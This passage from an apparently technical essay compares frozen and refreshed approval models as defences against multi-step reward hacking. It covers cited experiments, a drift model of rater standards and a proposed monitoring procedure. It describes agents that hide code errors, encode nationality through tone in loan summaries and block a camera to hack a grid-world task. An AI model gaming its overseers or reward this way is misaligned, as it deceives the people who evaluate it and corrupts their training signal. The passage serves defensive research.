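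The doubt about retraining also applies here. If the agent hides errors for months because a frozen model rewards doing so, the people who read its code may come to see this as normal. Some of them may then provide the judgements used to train the next model.

### A frozen policy inside the approval

Multi-step reward hacking can return even if a company freezes every part of the approval, as long as the approval depends on outcomes. In one version of Farquhar and colleagues' loan task, a frozen model made the decision, and the result served as approval for the summary. The scorer did not change during training, but the agent still learned to signal nationality through tone. When the researchers swapped the nationality on otherwise identical applications, the decisions changed.

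Another of their tests helps explain how a frozen decision maker can be exploited. They took summaries from an agent under ordinary training and compared the agent's decisions with those of a frozen model that read the same summaries. Early in training, the agent had only a small advantage, because it was mostly exploiting habits the frozen model already had, such as responding to a gloomy description. Its advantage grew later as it learned signals that it could read better than the frozen model. Freezing the decision maker doesn't prevent an agent from exploiting existing habits, because this doesn't require two learners to coordinate.

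The equivalent mistake in the coding case would be to score each proposed step by letting a frozen copy of the agent finish the program and counting how many tests pass. The agent could then learn to write steps that lead the copy to code that passes the tests without solving the problem. An approval model that predicts a step's usefulness from the step and its history avoids this, though its predictions may be worse.

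### Learned approval in the grid world

In Heath's version of the camera grid world, the learned approval came from two simple classifiers. For each situation and action, one estimated the probability that the agent would go on to do the intended task, and the other the probability that it would go on to hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

| Training | Intended behaviour | Reward hacking |
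|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 11.9% | 0% |

The agent with learned approval did neither in about 88 per cent of cases. An agent that seldom manages to push one block into the hole is unlikely to block the camera and push in two, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Heath acknowledges that the training was short, that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything, and that most settings had only one run.

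One of the classifiers also learned from examples of the hack, so the approval could penalise it directly. A company would often lack this advantage, because raters can't supply examples of a hack they have never thought of. Longer training with an approval model trained without examples of the camera trick would be a harder test.

### What studies of retraining measure

Persistent errors, ageing and lock-in are reasons to refresh a frozen model by replacing it with one fitted to newer human judgements. Several recent studies examine repeated retraining, and most find that it helps.

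*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested four rounds of training. In each round, the researchers collected preferences on the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, fitted a new reward model and trained the policy again. The policies exploited the reward model less in later rounds, but the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth. Fitting each reward model to the data from all rounds so far worked better than using only the newest data. Restarting from the original policy each round was safest, because policies that had learned to exploit an early reward model often failed to recover under a better one.

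In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared retraining schedules for a 9-billion-parameter language model. One method fitted the reward model once, another refitted it after every 25,600 choices, and others updated it after every 64. Shorter intervals help more, but fitting a new model from scratch each time soon takes a lot of computation. Their best method updated continuously and asked for choices between the pairs of responses it was most uncertain about. It needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the results that fitting the reward model once achieved with 200,000. This gives a company that pays for human judgements a strong financial reason not to freeze its model.

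But both studies used a fixed language model as the labeller, so the results reflect the benefits of newer judgements but not the harm that changing raters could do. Asking raters about the most uncertain pairs could add to that harm, since they would see an unusual mixture of items, and the dot experiments found that the mixture can shift people's standards.

Some methods update the reward model without asking people for new ratings. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) studies a reward model that learns during training from the policy's responses and its own scores for them, and compares it with one that never updates. Since people don't rate responses during this training, they can't get tired or used to what they see. However, the agent's outputs can again change how the reward model scores, and no new human judgement corrects it if its scoring gets worse.

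### Refreshing in the drift model

In the comment example, live rating moves the rater's standard by 0.5 lines over 50 steps. Suppose she instead labels 50 outputs from an agent trained on a frozen model, and the company fits a new model to her standard afterwards. The outputs stay 0.2 lines above her old standard while she labels them, and her standard moves 92 per cent of the way towards them. The new model's standard is therefore about 0.185 lines higher than the old one. The agent then adapts to the new model, and the next refresh raises the standard by another 0.185 lines.

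Fresh raters start from the original standard, but they read outputs written for their predecessors' taste. Let $m_k$ be the frozen model's shift after $k$ refreshes, and $q$ the share of the gap that a rater closes while she labels $n$ outputs. Then

$$m_{k+1}=q\,(m_k+0.2),\qquad q=1-0.95^{\,n},\qquad \text{with limit}\quad \frac{0.2\,q}{1-q}$$

| Who supplies the labels | Shift after one refresh | After ten | Limit |
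|---|---|---|---|
| Same raters, 50 labels each | 0.185 lines | 1.85 lines | None |
| Fresh raters, 50 labels each | 0.185 lines | 1.3 lines | 2.4 lines |
| Fresh raters, 10 labels each | 0.08 lines | 0.13 lines | 0.13 lines |

Over ten batches of 50 labels, or 500 judgements, live rating would move the standard by 5 lines. Freezing between batches therefore prevents more than half of the drift, even with the same raters. With fresh raters, drift depends heavily on how many outputs each person labels, because someone who labels only ten doesn't have time to get used to them.

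Taking each rater's standard at the end of her batch is pessimistic. If the new model captures her average standard over the batch, the limit for fresh raters with 50 labels falls from 2.4 lines to about 0.34. Fitting the model to all earlier batches as well also slows the drift. With end-of-batch standards, it reduces the shift after ten refreshes from 1.3 lines to about 0.35, although the shift still slowly approaches 2.4. However, it also slows the spread of useful lessons. If raters learn about hidden errors just before the tenth refresh, only one batch in eleven reflects what they learned.

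Showing raters older work also limits the drift. If half of each rater's 50 outputs come from the agent as it was before training, at the original standard, the limit is about 0.17 lines. That is nearly as low as when each rater gives only ten labels, and it needs fewer people. Collecting 2,000 labels on new outputs would take 200 raters at ten labels each, but only 80 raters if each judges 25 new outputs and 25 old ones.

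### A combined procedure

A company could combine these measures as follows. The procedure is a proposal, and its numbers are examples.

Before training, the company recruits raters who know the work but haven't rated this agent. They use the original guidelines to judge short batches that mix the agent's outputs with older ones. Engineers check a sample of the judgements against known answers and correct any consistent mistakes. The company then fits the approval model, freezes its weights, instructions and memory, and records how it scores a set of anchor items.

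During training, only the model scores the agent's steps. Every month, a small group of fresh raters judges the anchor items and a sample of new outputs without knowing which are which. Their judgements go into a file for checking the model and don't affect the agent's rewards. The company compares them with the model's scores and decides what to do:

| Agreement between fresh raters and the model | Likely explanation | Response |
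|---|---|---|
| As high as at the start, on old and new outputs | The model still fits | Keep it |
| Lower on new outputs only | The model has aged, or the agent is exploiting an error | Refresh if known answers support the raters |
| Lower on both | The standard of newly recruited raters has changed | Find the reason first, and refresh only if it is a good one |

Suppose agreement was 85 per cent at the start and each comparison uses 500 judgements. The margin of error for a change is then about 4 percentage points, so it is reasonable to look more closely after a fall of 5 points. Checking every month raises the chance of a false alarm at some point, which is a reason to use a test designed for repeated checking, such as the one based on a gambler's wealth.

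This rule is better than replacing the model on a fixed date, which would bring in changes in the raters' standards even when the model didn't need replacing. But the rule fails if fresh raters miss the same error as the model. Engineers should therefore also investigate some of the highest-scoring steps, because training steers the agent towards steps that the model overrates. If they find a serious fault, such as code that hides errors, the company should replace the model without waiting for the monthly figures. It should also relabel the old judgements that rewarded the fault, because otherwise they will outnumber the new ones in the next model's training data.

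A new model can also make mistakes that the old one didn't. When Anthropic strengthened its classifier, the new version caught about half of the attacks in a separate test set that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2 per cent of those that the old one had caught. A single accuracy figure wouldn't show these losses, so the company should run both models on the same steps with known answers, look at each case where they disagree, and switch only if the gains outweigh the losses. It can then restart the agent from its original version, so that it doesn't keep habits learned from the old model's errors.
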